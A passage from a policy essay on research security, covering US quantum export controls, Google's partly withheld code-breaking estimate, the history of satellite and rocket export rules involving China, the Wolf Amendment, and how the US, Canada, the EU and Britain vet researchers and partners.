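
The United States also restricts sales to particular buyers. In May 2024 the Commerce Department put more than 20 Chinese quantum organisations on its Entity List, including the University of Science and Technology of China, whose physicists have built some of China's leading quantum computers. Commerce accused them of acquiring or trying to acquire American items to advance China's quantum capabilities. American exports to a listed buyer generally need a licence whether or not they meet the thresholds, and this includes ordinary cables and amplifiers.

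China is also learning to make the equipment itself. Wired-Gov's *Export Controls Accelerate China's Quantum Supply Chain* (2025) argues that the controls have sped this up. Its photograph shows technicians in Hefei assembling a refrigerator for quantum computing in April 2025. China would surely have tried to make its own refrigerators anyway, but the controls give its manufacturers customers who can no longer easily buy abroad.

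Export licensing doesn't prevent espionage, so the FBI also leads a Quantum Information Science Counterintelligence Protection Team. The team belongs to a task force of more than 45 government agencies and grew out of a 2018 law on quantum research, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *FBI Battles Foreign Adversaries Targeting U.S. Quantum Tech, Bolstering National Security*. It helps companies, universities and government laboratories improve their cyber defences, and coordinates investigations. This could help counter the concealed recruitment and theft that export rules miss. But the FBI's public description doesn't mention any thefts the team has stopped, so outsiders can't tell how well the team works.

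### Should researchers publish a better way to break codes?

Google's March 2026 estimate gave the resources needed for the attack but left out the circuits, the exact sequences of operations that a quantum computer would run. Google had previously published its work on quantum code-breaking in full. In the paper, quoted in Succinct's *What Google's Quantum Paper Means for Crypto*, Google cited the "escalating risk that detailed cryptanalytic blueprints could be weaponized". It developed the approach in coordination with the US government, according to SecurityWeek.

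Google backed its estimate with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone verify a statement without learning the secret behind it. Here, the statement was that Google had a working circuit of a certain size. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* presents this as a way to support the estimates without leaking details of the attack. Defenders would still learn how soon they need new encryption.

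Both halves of the plan soon had problems. In April the security company Trail of Bits exploited flaws in Google's proof software to make a false proof pass as valid. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the company "proved" it had an attack that needed even fewer computing resources, though it had not found one. Google fixed the software, and its scientific claims stand. But outsiders could not check those claims by examining the circuits, so a bug in the software mattered far more than it would have in an ordinary paper.

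The secret lasted about two months. On 1 June Gidney congratulated André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, on matching the hidden circuits and slightly reducing one of the main resources they require. Schrottenloher had used Google's earlier papers, one of which explained a more efficient way to multiply numbers on a quantum computer. The Google team had expected this, because multiplication is the most resource-intensive step in the attack.

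Gidney had wanted to try the experiment but now thinks researchers should simply publish, because announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing a solution exists can be enough for them to find it. He also points out that a violent attacker can learn from a proof whom to threaten.

His argument is convincing for now. Suppose an attacker's largest machine has *M* physical qubits, the old method needs *Q*<sub>old</sub> and the new one needs *Q*<sub>new</sub>. Publishing the new circuit makes an attack possible only if *Q*<sub>new</sub> ≤ *M* < *Q*<sub>old</sub>. With *M* in the thousands and *Q*<sub>new</sub> just under 500,000, no one can use the circuit for an attack yet. A lower qubit requirement might persuade a government to start building a machine, but Google published the requirement anyway.

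Secrecy would make more sense if *M* came close to *Q*<sub>new</sub> while many systems still used the old encryption, but it would have to last until those systems had switched. Gidney worries about hardware companies, which may need years to switch. Two months of secrecy would help them very little, although a method that followed less easily from earlier papers might stay hidden longer. Delaying the attack only postpones the damage for messages that adversaries have already recorded.

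Google made the decision itself. An export licence could not have settled it, because US rules exempt software and technology that anyone may freely obtain. A company that discovers an attack that needs far less computing power would do well to warn the makers of vulnerable systems first, then publish on a date fixed in advance so that the warning period can't become permanent secrecy.

### Too early or too late?

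Critics say the controls divide a small field before anyone knows what it is good for. BIS itself describes quantum computing as a global effort in which researchers in one part of the world often borrow and improve ideas from another. *Exploring fair access to quantum computing* (Lane and Vermaas, 2025) makes the related argument that restricting who may use a quantum computer also restricts which uses people discover, and that Europe should stop treating other countries' benefit as its own loss.

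Lane and Vermaas asked researchers on a European project to build a large quantum computer who should benefit from it. More than 95% considered public goods within the EU important, but over half saw little relevance in using the machine to reduce global inequality. Many reasoned that European taxpayers had paid for it. These results show how hard it will be to persuade even scientists that the machine should help reduce global inequality. Lane and Vermaas accept that there are security reasons for some limits, including code-breaking and the risk that a competitor copies the technology.

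Supporters of early controls reply that by the time a military use is proven, rivals will already have the equipment. If a licence requirement turns out to be unnecessary, a government can cancel it, but it can't take back an exported refrigerator or the experience engineers gained from using it. The White House thinks future breakthroughs could have "profound implications" for sensing, communications, computing and information security.

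But early controls can't always be undone either, because any Chinese suppliers they help to establish will remain after Washington lifts the restrictions. The case for acting early is therefore strongest for equipment that a rival would take many years to replace, and weak for equipment it is about to make itself.

Thresholds also need regular revision. In the 1990s the United States repeatedly had to raise its limits on exported computers because ordinary machines kept reaching them. Quantum computers will probably outgrow their limits too if they improve as their makers hope. Unless BIS then revises its table, a rule meant for the most advanced machines will cover standard laboratory equipment.

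## Protecting space research

Governments restricted rocket technology decades before they worried about quantum computers, because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can, with some changes, carry a warhead to another continent. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on an intercontinental missile in 1957. China adapted its early Long March launchers from missiles. Its missile programme began under Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States had deported in 1955.

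### What launchers and missiles share

A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7.8 kilometres per second, and an intercontinental missile reaches about 7. The rocket equation shows how much the difference matters:

Δ*v* = *v<sub>e</sub>* ln(*m*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub>)

Here Δ*v* is the speed the rocket gains, *v<sub>e</sub>* is the speed of its exhaust, *m*<sub>0</sub> is its mass at take-off and *m*<sub>1</sub> is its mass once the fuel is used up. With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second, *m*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub> must be about 13.5 to reach orbit and 10.3 to reach missile speed. A launcher must therefore be about 31% heavier at take-off than a missile with the same final mass. Real rockets need extra speed to overcome gravity and air resistance, but the 31% doesn't change if both need the same extra speed.

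At a mass ratio of 13.5, fuel makes up about 93% of take-off mass, which leaves very little for tanks, engines and payload. Launchers and missiles both address this by dropping empty stages during flight, so both need engines that ignite in the air, stages that separate cleanly and guidance that keeps the rocket on course. A warhead also has to survive re-entry, and a missile has to be ready at short notice. Many launchers would make poor weapons because they burn liquid oxygen, which crews load shortly before lift-off, but their engineers' know-how would still help a missile programme.

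The Missile Technology Control Regime, which dates from 1987, treats the two alike. Its strictest controls apply to any complete rocket that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, whatever its purpose. Other space research is further from weapons:

| Activity | Use to a rival's armed forces | Most sensitive part |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Very high | Engines, guidance, staging, analysis of failures |
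| Communications satellites | Moderate, since armies can also rent commercial capacity | Radiation-resistant chips, protection against jamming |
| Earth observation | High for sharp images and radar, low for coarse climate data | Sensors, image processing |
| Space science | Low for rock samples and published data | Detectors, precise pointing systems |

Civilian and military uses of space technology overlap. A radar satellite that maps coastlines through cloud can also find ships, and an infrared detector built for astronomy may closely resemble one that spots missile launches.

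### Advice about a failed rocket

In 1988 the Reagan administration agreed to let American-built satellites fly on Chinese rockets, which were cheap but unreliable. Launches of these satellites failed in December 1992, January 1995 and February 1996. In the last failure, a Long March 3B carrying Intelsat 708 crashed near a village just after lift-off and killed at least six people.

Engineers from two American manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, then met Chinese engineers to review China's explanation of the crash. According to a 1999 congressional committee account, quoted in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), the Americans disputed the Chinese findings, identified two other possible failure points and recommended more tests. The Pentagon concluded that this help very likely led China to the true cause, and that the companies had committed a serious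 violation by providing it without a licence. Loral settled the government's charges for $20 million in 2002. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003.

Long March rockets then flew without a failure from late 1996 until 2009. This fits the Pentagon's suspicion, but China's engineers were also learning from their own crashes, and nobody can tell how much each contributed. The harmful transfer was advice about a rocket. The satellite's design was a lesser concern, and the satellite itself burned up or broke apart in the crash.

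Congress nevertheless tightened the rules on satellites. In 1996 the government had moved commercial communications satellites from the State Department's arms list, the US Munitions List, to the Commerce Department's more flexible dual-use list. In October 1998 Congress ordered them back onto the arms list because of the allegations alone, before the congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox had finished its work. The satellites returned to the list in March 1999, a change the Air Force Research Laboratory attributes instead to the committee's report.

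### Satellites without American parts

Listing satellites as arms made them subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). An American manufacturer now needed approval to discuss technical performance with a foreign customer, to give details to insurers in London or to ship the satellite to a foreign launch site. A foreign manufacturer that used American parts also needed US government permission to re-export the finished satellite.

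No other country controlled commercial satellites this strictly, according to the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012). Other governments treated them as dual-use goods, and some placed no further restrictions on parts built into another country's satellite. A buyer who wanted freedom to sell a satellite or launch it in China therefore had good reason to avoid American components.

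The French company Alcatel announced in the early 2000s that it would build an "ITAR-free" satellite. Its market share rose from around 10% in 1998 to over 20% by 2004, according to The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry*. Chinese operators stopped buying satellites covered by the American rules and ordered at least six from European and Israeli suppliers. China also developed its own large satellite platform, the DFH-4, and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela.

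American companies lost orders from friendly countries too. The Space Review reports that Arabsat chose the European manufacturer Astrium in 2003 over its usual American supplier, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared licensing delays. Telesat Canada also turned to Astrium after tiring of the paperwork.

### How much did the rule cost?

Estimates of the American decline vary with what they count:

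| Source | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The Space Review | US share of commercial satellite manufacturing | From an average of 83% before 1999 to 50% |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | US share of all commercial communications satellites | Down 20% since 1999 |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | US share of those in geostationary orbit | Down 10% since 1999 |

In the late 1990s, American companies were launching Iridium and Globalstar, two large constellations in low orbits. These launches raised the American share in measures that count more than geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator. That share would have fallen once the constellations were complete, even under the old rules. The smaller fall in the American share of geostationary satellites is probably a better guide to the effect of the controls, though it also had other causes.

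The telecommunications slump after 2000 cut orders everywhere. Many operators are partly state-owned, so foreign policy can influence which supplier they choose. The Space Review also points out that France part-owned Alcatel. The European Space Agency funded the development of competing parts, though some American companies say it did so partly to escape ITAR.

The Air Force Research Laboratory used a mandatory survey of 202 companies and business units, which reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales to ITAR from 2003 to 2006. That equals about 17% of their foreign sales in those years but only 1.4% of their total space sales, most of which went to American customers. The companies had an interest in looser rules, so the figure may be too high. The State Department denied fewer than 1% of licence applications, and most of the reported losses came from delay. Agreements that let engineers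 give technical help abroad took more than three months to approve on average.

The rule did harm, though less than the fall from 83% to 50% suggests. Keeping an important capability from China might have justified that harm, but China could buy comparable satellites elsewhere. The Departments of Defense and State found that strict controls also reduced what the US government knew about other countries' space programmes, because those countries stopped buying American parts.

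The rule also directed officials' attention to the wrong activities. Before launches in Russia, American monitors had to watch a satellite's transport to the site, and the manufacturer had to guard the custom-made table that had held it, even after the satellite was on the rocket. But the law did not require monitoring of talks between American and Russian engineers about modifying a Russian engine for a new American launcher, though those talks were much closer to the kind of help that had caused the scandal.

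### The partial reversal

In 2012 the two departments recommended that the president regain the power to decide which satellites belonged on the arms list. Congress agreed in January 2013, and new rules in 2014 returned control of most commercial communications satellites, less capable imaging satellites and many of their parts to the Commerce Department.

The departments had acknowledged that a country with little experience in space could use these satellites for basic military communications, imaging or jamming, so exporters still had to meet Commerce's licensing rules. Purely military satellites, the best imaging satellites and help with foreign launches stayed on the arms list. Congress also kept the ban on sending American satellites to China, including for launch.

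This change fit the original danger better because it kept the controls on launch advice and relaxed them for goods that allies could buy elsewhere. But it came about 15 years after Congress imposed the stricter rule, and by then European manufacturers had built a business on avoiding it.

### The Wolf Amendment

In 2011 Congress extended the separation from China to science by passing the Wolf Amendment, written by Representative Frank Wolf. It bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China" (Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment*). It also bars spending to host official Chinese visitors at NASA facilities. The amendment is part of NASA's annual funding law, so Congress has to renew it each year, and has done so under both parties.

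A project can go ahead if Congress authorises it or the FBI certifies that it poses no national security risk. The amendment also leaves NASA free to work with China in groups that include other countries. For university scientists, the limit depends largely on where a paper's authors work. NASA counts a paper as bilateral if all its authors work for American or Chinese institutions, even if no money changes hands, according to the House Select Committee on China's May 2026 report, *Research Security for America's Future in Space*.

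The first prominent dispute came in 2013, when NASA's Ames Research Center turned away Chinese applicants from a conference on planets outside the solar system. Several American astronomers boycotted the meeting. Wolf also objected, saying his amendment restricted dealings with China's government and companies and did not ban individual scientists. NASA then reopened registration to the applicants.

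The exception has worked for lunar samples. China's Chang'e 5 mission brought back about 1.7 kilograms of rock and soil in 2020, including some of the youngest volcanic material ever collected from the Moon. In late 2023, after completing the certification process, NASA told the researchers it funds that they could apply to study the material. The permission covered only the Chang'e 5 samples. In April 2025, China's space agency approved loans to institutions including Brown and Stony Brook universities.

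### Hundreds of papers, fewer than 50 certificates

The House Select Committee on China found that NASA had reported fewer than 50 certifications since 2011. The committee identified more than 2,000 publications from the past ten years for review and considered hundreds of them possible violations. It believed that many projects had probably gone ahead without the approval they needed.

That is plausible, but the publications vary widely. Some relied only on open NASA data. Others thanked NASA without giving a grant number, so it is unclear whether NASA paid for the joint work. The subjects range from gene sequencing to fluid dynamics research with an institute that also works on hypersonic flight. A gene-sequencing paper may break the same rule, but it would help China's armed forces much less than the fluid dynamics research.

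The committee also describes cases in which the word "bilateral" is hard to apply:

- Two postdoctoral researchers at Texas A&M University named Chinese institutions as second affiliations.
- A team from Illinois worked with the University of Nottingham Ningbo China, a joint venture with a British university that operates under Chinese law.
- A Houston researcher and a Chinese defence laboratory used Japanese satellite data that anyone could download.

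The committee wonders whether the Japanese data made the Houston project multilateral. If it did, researchers could escape the ban by adding data from another country, although the Chinese laboratory would learn just as much. This weakness is in the amendment itself, which depends on the number of countries in a project, even though that number has little bearing on what a partner can learn.

A December 2024 settlement by the University of Delaware provides stronger evidence. It resolved allegations that the university had failed to tell NASA about a professor's Chinese university post, talent programme membership and Chinese research funding. The professor worked on satellite radar images. According to the committee, he was also the scientific lead of a Chinese project to build a small radar satellite, and the two jobs appear to have overlapped in time. The committee asks whether American-funded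 research helped the Chinese project, but doesn't establish that it did.

### NASA shuts out Chinese nationals

On 5 September 2025, NASA began barring Chinese nationals from its computer systems and meetings, according to anonymous sources cited in the American Institute of Physics (AIP) newsletter *The Week of Sept. 15, 2025* (2025). Chinese citizens with valid visas could previously work on NASA research as contractors or students, but not as staff (AFP's *NASA blocks Chinese citizens from working on space programs* (2025)). NASA confirmed that it had restricted "physical and cybersecurity access to our facilities, materials, and network", but did not tell AIP how many people this affected.

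This measure restricts access by citizenship, not by ties to Chinese institutions as the Wolf Amendment does. A Chinese doctoral student who has studied only in the United States would therefore lose access, while an American with an undisclosed post at a Chinese university would keep it. The measure makes it harder for a Chinese citizen to copy files from NASA's network, but it would not have prevented the concealment the government alleged in Delaware.

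NASA has since added checks that address concealment more directly. It has opened a research security office, begun using software to find risky partnerships and updated its grant conditions. The House committee, which is otherwise very critical of NASA's record, calls these changes a model for other agencies.

The White House budget office has proposed a much wider ban. Its draft rule on federal grants would in effect extend the Wolf Amendment to every agency and every scientist with federal funding, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026). The public sent in nearly half a million comments. The Post analysed 50,000 and found that about 88% were negative, though commenters are not a representative sample. A temporary funding law delayed the rule from October to December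 2026. McLean (2026) reported in *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* that it was still a proposal on 7 December.

### Britain's different answer

In November 2025 Britain named planetary science and astronomy as one of four areas for scientific cooperation with China. The others are climate and environment, health, and agriculture. RUSI's *Who Pays the Price for Managing China-Related Risks in UK Universities?* argues that other governments should publish lists of permitted fields. Universities could then plan long projects in those fields and spend their limited time for checks on sensitive ones.

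The scientific case for working with China is strong where China has something nobody else can offer. A scientist at Britain's Open University has received lunar samples from China's Chang'e 5 mission. British scientists who examine such samples share some analytical skill and get access to material Britain could not collect itself. The University of Leicester leads work on the X-ray camera for Smile, a European-Chinese satellite designed to study how the solar wind affects Earth's magnetic field.

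The House committee defends the American approach by arguing that military-civil fusion integrates China's civilian, commercial and military space programmes so closely that cooperation with one can strengthen the others. It also argues that China limits foreign access to its programmes while benefiting from Western openness. The sample loans are evidence against the second claim, at least for lunar science. The first is more convincing for engineering, since the people who design a scientific spacecraft may also work on a military one.

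Supporters of cooperation add that contact lowers the risk of misunderstanding in orbit. The committee replies that this assumes China will be open. But exchanging orbital data to avoid a collision requires little trust, and NASA exchanged such data with China's Mars mission in 2021.

In 1992, China approved a human spaceflight plan that included a station, and it launched its first small orbital laboratory in September 2011, only months after the Wolf Amendment passed. These dates make it doubtful that China built its own station because of the amendment, although the headline of Space Daily's *China was effectively shut out of the International Space Station* (2026) suggests this. But the policy may still leave the United States without access to a station later. The International Space Station is due to retire around 2030, and if no commercial replacement is ready, China could have the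 only permanently crewed station in Earth orbit.

Britain's approach fits the science better because it treats telescopes differently from rocket engines. But a project's field is only a rough guide to its risk. Analysing moon rock with a Chinese team seems safe, while designing a sensitive infrared camera with them might transfer controlled technology. Even in an approved field, a university may not know who pays its partner, which was the problem in the CGTRI case. British universities therefore still need to check individual projects. The European Union instead limits which countries' organisations can join some of its space projects.

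### When companies do the work

The Wolf Amendment covers NASA and White House money, but private companies now carry out most Western launches and build most of the satellites. By 1999, commercial satellite revenues were already about double those from governments and armed forces, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. Export rules therefore matter more to much of the industry than conditions on research grants.

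Launchers and their engines remain mainly on the State Department's arms list. The State Department's rules on foreign staff are stricter than Commerce's because they count every citizenship a person has ever held, while Commerce's count only the latest. An engineer born in China who is now Canadian therefore still counts as Chinese when seeking access to a rocket design on the arms list, unless the engineer has become a US permanent resident or citizen.

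Companies can also misread the rules. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, the largest launch company, for discouraging refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs. SpaceX had said that export law let it hire only citizens and permanent residents, but the law also lets it hire refugees and people with asylum. The department moved to drop the case in 2025. Smaller firms have more trouble with the rules. Many companies that answered the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* did not understand the export rules for their own products.

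The rules have loosened for allies, but China remains excluded. In October 2024, Commerce removed licence requirements for exporting some satellite technology to Australia, Britain and Canada, and certain parts to more than 40 countries. The White House has also included space in its recent technology agreements with partner countries.

In August 2023 the FBI, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center and the Air Force's investigators warned space companies that foreign intelligence services were targeting their technology through methods such as hacking, investment through intermediaries and attempts to recruit technical staff. The warning signs included unexpected requests to visit a factory and offers of joint ventures from companies with hidden owners. Such advice could help a start-up that has no security department, but companies are not required to follow it.

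Reusable rockets suggest how long a lead in launch can last. SpaceX first landed an orbital rocket's booster in December 2015. Ten years later, the Chinese company LandSpace reached orbit with Zhuque-3, which has a similar design, but lost the booster during its landing attempt. Export controls may have contributed to the delay by keeping detailed designs from Chinese engineers. But European companies, which faced much lighter restrictions, had not landed an orbital booster by then either, so most of the delay probably came from the difficulty of the engineering.

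## Vetting researchers, partners and funders

Most university research needs no export licence, so governments that want to protect it have to influence whom researchers work with and who pays them. They do this by vetting people, partners and funders before a project starts and sometimes while it runs. Most countries combine the three main methods.

Disclosure requires researchers to declare their jobs, funding and other ties, so that a funder can decide whether any of them matter. A researcher who wants to hide a second salary will leave it off the form, but the false statement can then be an offence in itself, as it was in Charles Lieber's case. Disclosure also catches honest people who forget an unpaid title or misread a question.

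A government can publish a list of institutions, and funders then refuse to pay for work with them. Lists are quick to use, and applicants can check them in advance. But a large university may have both a missile laboratory and a marine biology department, and listing the whole university blocks work with both. A missile laboratory that changes its name may also get through until somebody updates the list.

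In a risk assessment, an assessor judges each project by its subject, partners and possible uses. The assessor can tell a marine biologist from a missile engineer, but this takes time and expertise, and two assessors may disagree about the same project. Assessors also tend to make whichever mistake has milder consequences for them.

### What American applicants have to declare

Under NSPM-33 and its 2022 guidance, senior researchers on a federal grant application must declare all their appointments, paid or unpaid, and all their research support, including help in kind such as laboratory space or staff. If a researcher leaves something out, the agency can reject the application, bar the researcher from federal funding or refer the case to prosecutors.

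Congress added a ban in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, a law better known for subsidising chip factories. Federal agencies may not fund a project if one of its key researchers belongs to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program". The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, reproduces the legal definition in its vetting rules. A programme is malign only if it meets both of these conditions:

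- The researcher receives something of value, such as a salary, research money, travel or an honorific title, in return for at least one of nine things. These include handing over American intellectual property without permission, recruiting other researchers, hiding the arrangement from an employer, and accepting a contract that is almost impossible to leave.
- The sponsor is China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or an entity based in one of them, or the Pentagon has listed the programme or the institution behind it.

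A visiting professorship in Beijing is therefore allowed if the researcher declares it, can resign from it and breaks no grant conditions. The ban normally doesn't cover a secret contract with a university in Paris, however bad its terms, but hiding the contract from a federal funder would still break the disclosure rules. The definition covers the mirror laboratories the OECD describes, because one of the nine things is work that substantially duplicates a federally funded project.

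### The Pentagon's decision matrix

The Pentagon sets out its vetting rules in a matrix, which it updated on 9 March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells. After selecting a fundamental research proposal for a possible award, officials use the matrix to check each key researcher on four factors.

| Factor | Funding barred | Mitigation required, looking back five years |
|---|---|---|
| Talent programmes | Taking part in a malign programme now | Past participation, or co-authors who take part |
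| Funding | No automatic bar | Money from a country or entity of concern |
| Patents | No automatic bar | Filing a patent from US-funded research in a country of concern before filing in the United States, or a patent shared with someone at a listed entity |
| Listed entities | Doing the proposed research with a listed entity or its employees | A past post at a listed entity, or co-authors who work at one |

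Mitigation means reducing the risk enough for the project to go ahead, for instance by requiring more frequent reports or changing a team member. Programme officials decide case by case what to require, so the matrix combines a list with a risk assessment.

A restricted entity is an organisation that a government has listed to limit trade, funding or collaboration with it. The matrix draws its restricted entities from 13 government lists. The Department of War compiles one, the Section 1286 list, specifically to protect the research it funds. Most of the others have different purposes. One, for example, names companies that the government links to the forced labour of Uyghurs. That link is a good reason to refuse their goods, but weak evidence that they steal research.

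The matrix uses the lists as they stand on the day of the review, so a researcher who left a university in 2023 may need mitigation in 2026 if the government listed that university in the meantime.

The Department of War accepts that joint papers are "not, on their own, sufficient cause to deny funding", whereas some critics treat every paper with a defence laboratory as a failure. But a co-author at a listed entity still triggers mitigation, and scientists in some fields have many co-authors. If a physicist has written with 50 people in five years, and each has an independent 2% chance of working at a listed entity, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%. The check would flag most such physicists, and officials would have to work out which cases matter.

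### TRUST and the quantum trial

The National Science Foundation relies more on judging the project itself. In June 2024 it announced a process called TRUST (Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency), which its staff apply after reviewers have judged a proposal's scientific merit. They look at three things:

- whether the researchers currently hold posts at restricted entities or belong to malign talent programmes
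- whether they have failed to declare any posts or funding
- whether the research has foreseeable uses that affect national security

The foundation chose quantum proposals for the first trial, in the 2025 fiscal year, and planned to extend the process to other important technologies later. Quantum research is a small enough field for a trial, but it is also one of the hardest to assess because so few of its uses exist yet. Almost any improvement in quantum computing, such as a better qubit, might one day help to break codes, so that possibility does little to help a reviewer tell which proposals are riskier.

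TRUST may do little about the joint papers that worry critics most. Jeffrey Stoff's team counted papers written with Chinese defence laboratories, and the foundation provided most of the federal grant money behind them. A scientist would pass the first two checks if they had no post in China, declared everything and started working with such a laboratory a year after winning the grant.

*Growing Intersection between Research, Technological Development, and National Security*, by Swanström and Phachulia, summarizes a series of seminars on four countries. It describes American vetting as split between agencies, with many measures that are advisory and unevenly enforced. This partly repeats the view of Stoff, who spoke at both sessions on the United States. The Pentagon's bans, however, are binding, and in August 2026 it showed how much pressure it could apply.

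### Thirty universities, two weeks

On 17 August the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to review all identified foreign collaborations, assess how far these exposed sensitive or export-controlled research, and end the problematic ones. The universities had until 31 August to report, and their eligibility for future federal research funding depended on it.

The Pentagon did not publish the names of the 30 universities, but an unnamed official said they included Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Johns Hopkins, according to *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (Hollingsworth, 2026). Physics World notes that the department did not explain its choice either, and that the administration had already attacked prominent universities over unrelated matters such as their diversity policies. The House Select Committee on China, whose chairman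 welcomed the order, offers the more innocent explanation that many of the 30 had appeared in its own investigations. Without the names and the criteria, outsiders can't rule out either motive.

On 19 October, the department reported that all 30 audited universities had fully mitigated their relationships with entities on the latest Section 1286 list (*Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities*, 2026). The audits led to more than 80 "termination-related actions". The department praised seven universities, including Penn State and Virginia Tech, for going beyond the minimum.

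Eighty actions is fewer than three per university. The total includes precautionary breaks with organisations that were not on the list, but the department did not say how many and did not describe the relationships. An action could have been anything from closing a joint laboratory to cancelling an exchange agreement unused for years. *DOD Declares Foreign Partnerships Audit a Success* (Custer, 2026) reports the same verdict. The universities evidently complied, but nobody outside the process can tell whether doing so stopped any leaks.

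Universities break off partnerships as a precaution because the funding they could lose far exceeds what a partnership is worth. Keeping a partner makes financial sense only if *b* > *pF*, where *b* is the partnership's value to the university, *F* is the funding at stake, and *p* is the chance that keeping the partner costs the university that funding. Suppose the partnership is worth $200,000 a year and the university receives $100 million a year in federal research money. Ending the partnership is then the safer choice if *p* exceeds 0.2%, even if the partner is harmless. Under a threat this large, each university expands the short list into a much longer one of its own.

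Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the order implied wrongdoing without evidence. She told Hollingsworth that the council had helped develop the first version of the list, and that most of its members had since moved away from research partnerships with the institutions on it. She also feared that the government would hold universities liable for partnerships that began before the list existed. That fear seems reasonable, because the Pentagon already counts researchers' past posts this way in its matrix.

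### Canada's named institutions

Since May 2024, Canada's federal research councils have refused to fund a project that aims to advance one of the 11 sensitive technology areas if any researcher working on it is currently affiliated with an institution on a government list, or receives money or help in kind from one. The list named just over 100 institutions when it appeared in January 2024, most of them in China and the rest in Iran and Russia.

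Because both conditions must hold, the Canadian rule is narrower than the Pentagon's, which covers all the fundamental research the department funds. A marine biologist with a post at a listed university can still get a Canadian grant, but a quantum team's application would be rejected if even one member held such a post.

The list determines which ties matter, but the councils learn about those ties mainly from the researchers, who sign a statement that they have none. Canada's system therefore shares the main weakness of disclosure. It also covers only current ties, so a researcher can become eligible by resigning from a listed institution before applying. This is fair to people who have moved on and gives others a reason to cut their ties, but it does not stop someone from resigning on paper and continuing to work with the same colleagues.

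Canada has also paid universities to do the checking. Ben Moore of the Russell Group, which represents large British research universities, wrote in 2023 that a five-year Canadian scheme worth Ca$125 million had paid for safer laboratories, better cybersecurity and in-house security teams. Some universities had hired analysts who used public sources to investigate partners. The Russell Group wanted a similar British fund and put its cost at about £25 million a year.

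### Europe's advice and its exclusion clause

The European Union mostly gives advice on vetting. In its 2024 recommendation, the Council of the European Union asks research organisations to assess the risks of a collaboration before they agree to it, taking into account their own weak points, the field of research, the partner and the partner's country. The recommendation does not bind member states or universities.

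James and colleagues found that almost all of the seven countries they studied had some organisations with mature practices and others with less developed ones, often because these were small or could not afford the measures. Only a few countries had a central advice team, and by February 2025 none vetted foreign students and researchers as Britain does. France and Sweden were unusual in having legally binding security requirements for organisations that do certain sensitive work. When standards vary this much, a foreign partner turned down by one university can try a less careful one.

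The EU has stronger powers over research it funds itself. Article 22(5) of the regulation for Horizon Europe, its 2021 to 2027 research programme, covers projects related to the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security. The Commission can limit these projects to organisations based in member states, or in member states and certain other countries. It can also exclude foreign-controlled organisations based in the EU. In 2021 the Commission proposed using the clause to keep Britain, Israel and Switzerland out of many quantum and space projects, but it relaxed the limits after researchers and several member states objected.

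The clause applies only to organisations, regardless of their employees' nationality. A Chinese citizen employed by a university in Munich can join a restricted quantum project, while a Swiss university with an all-Swiss team may have to stay out. This makes sense if the aim is to keep patents and suppliers in Europe, but it is a poor way to stop tacit knowledge from leaving, because researchers take that knowledge with them when they move.

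### Britain's checks

Britain vets some foreign students and researchers before they arrive. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), they need Foreign Office clearance for postgraduate study or research in sensitive subjects. The scheme began in 2007 and originally covered only students. Citizens of the EU and of close partners such as the United States, Canada and Japan are exempt.

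After MI5's alert about CGTRI, the Conservative MP Alicia Kearns asked whether the government would reform the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS). The Foreign Office replied on 26 October that it had no current plans to do so in connection with the alert (UK Parliament, *China General Technology Research Institute*, 2026). There is some justification for this, because ATAS checks people who want to come to Britain, and the alert concerned academics already linked to British universities. Stricter checks on new arrivals would not have revealed who was paying for the projects.

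The Foreign Office said universities "remain responsible for due diligence" on collaborations and can consult the government's Research Collaboration Advice Team. The team cannot forbid a project. According to Swanström and Phachulia, Britain's system is more institutionalised than those of the United States, Sweden and Estonia, but smaller universities still struggle to apply it.

British critics disagree about what the vetting system gets wrong. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *China and the UK economy* (2026), published on 2 November, argues for "risk-managed growth" in dealings with China, with trade sorted into red, amber and green zones. Times Higher Education's *UK response to research security threats ‘lacks agility and speed’* (2026) reports the MPs' view that slow vetting forces cautious universities to give up "potentially valuable" collaborations.

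The Council on Geostrategy (2025), a British think tank, worries about harmful projects that go ahead. It wants the government to recognise China officially as a threat, apply existing security laws more thoroughly and create a scientific board to advise on collaboration with China. But it also wants a stronger advice team, and the MPs want a better-resourced system. Both are probably right, because a team with more staff could clear harmless projects faster and would have more time for the doubtful ones.

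Chatham House's *How the UK should protect its science and tech research* (2026) argues for a more systemic approach, since the openness that British universities thrive on also exposes their knowledge to theft, unauthorised transfer and misuse. RUSI published a warning that research security will become a "box-ticking exercise" unless academics change their attitudes. Academics seem far from persuaded. In September, Times Higher Education covered critical findings released ahead of a planned government strategy.

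### Should the rules name countries?

The American ban on malign talent programmes names four countries, while the Council of the European Union asks its members not to single out particular countries in their policies.

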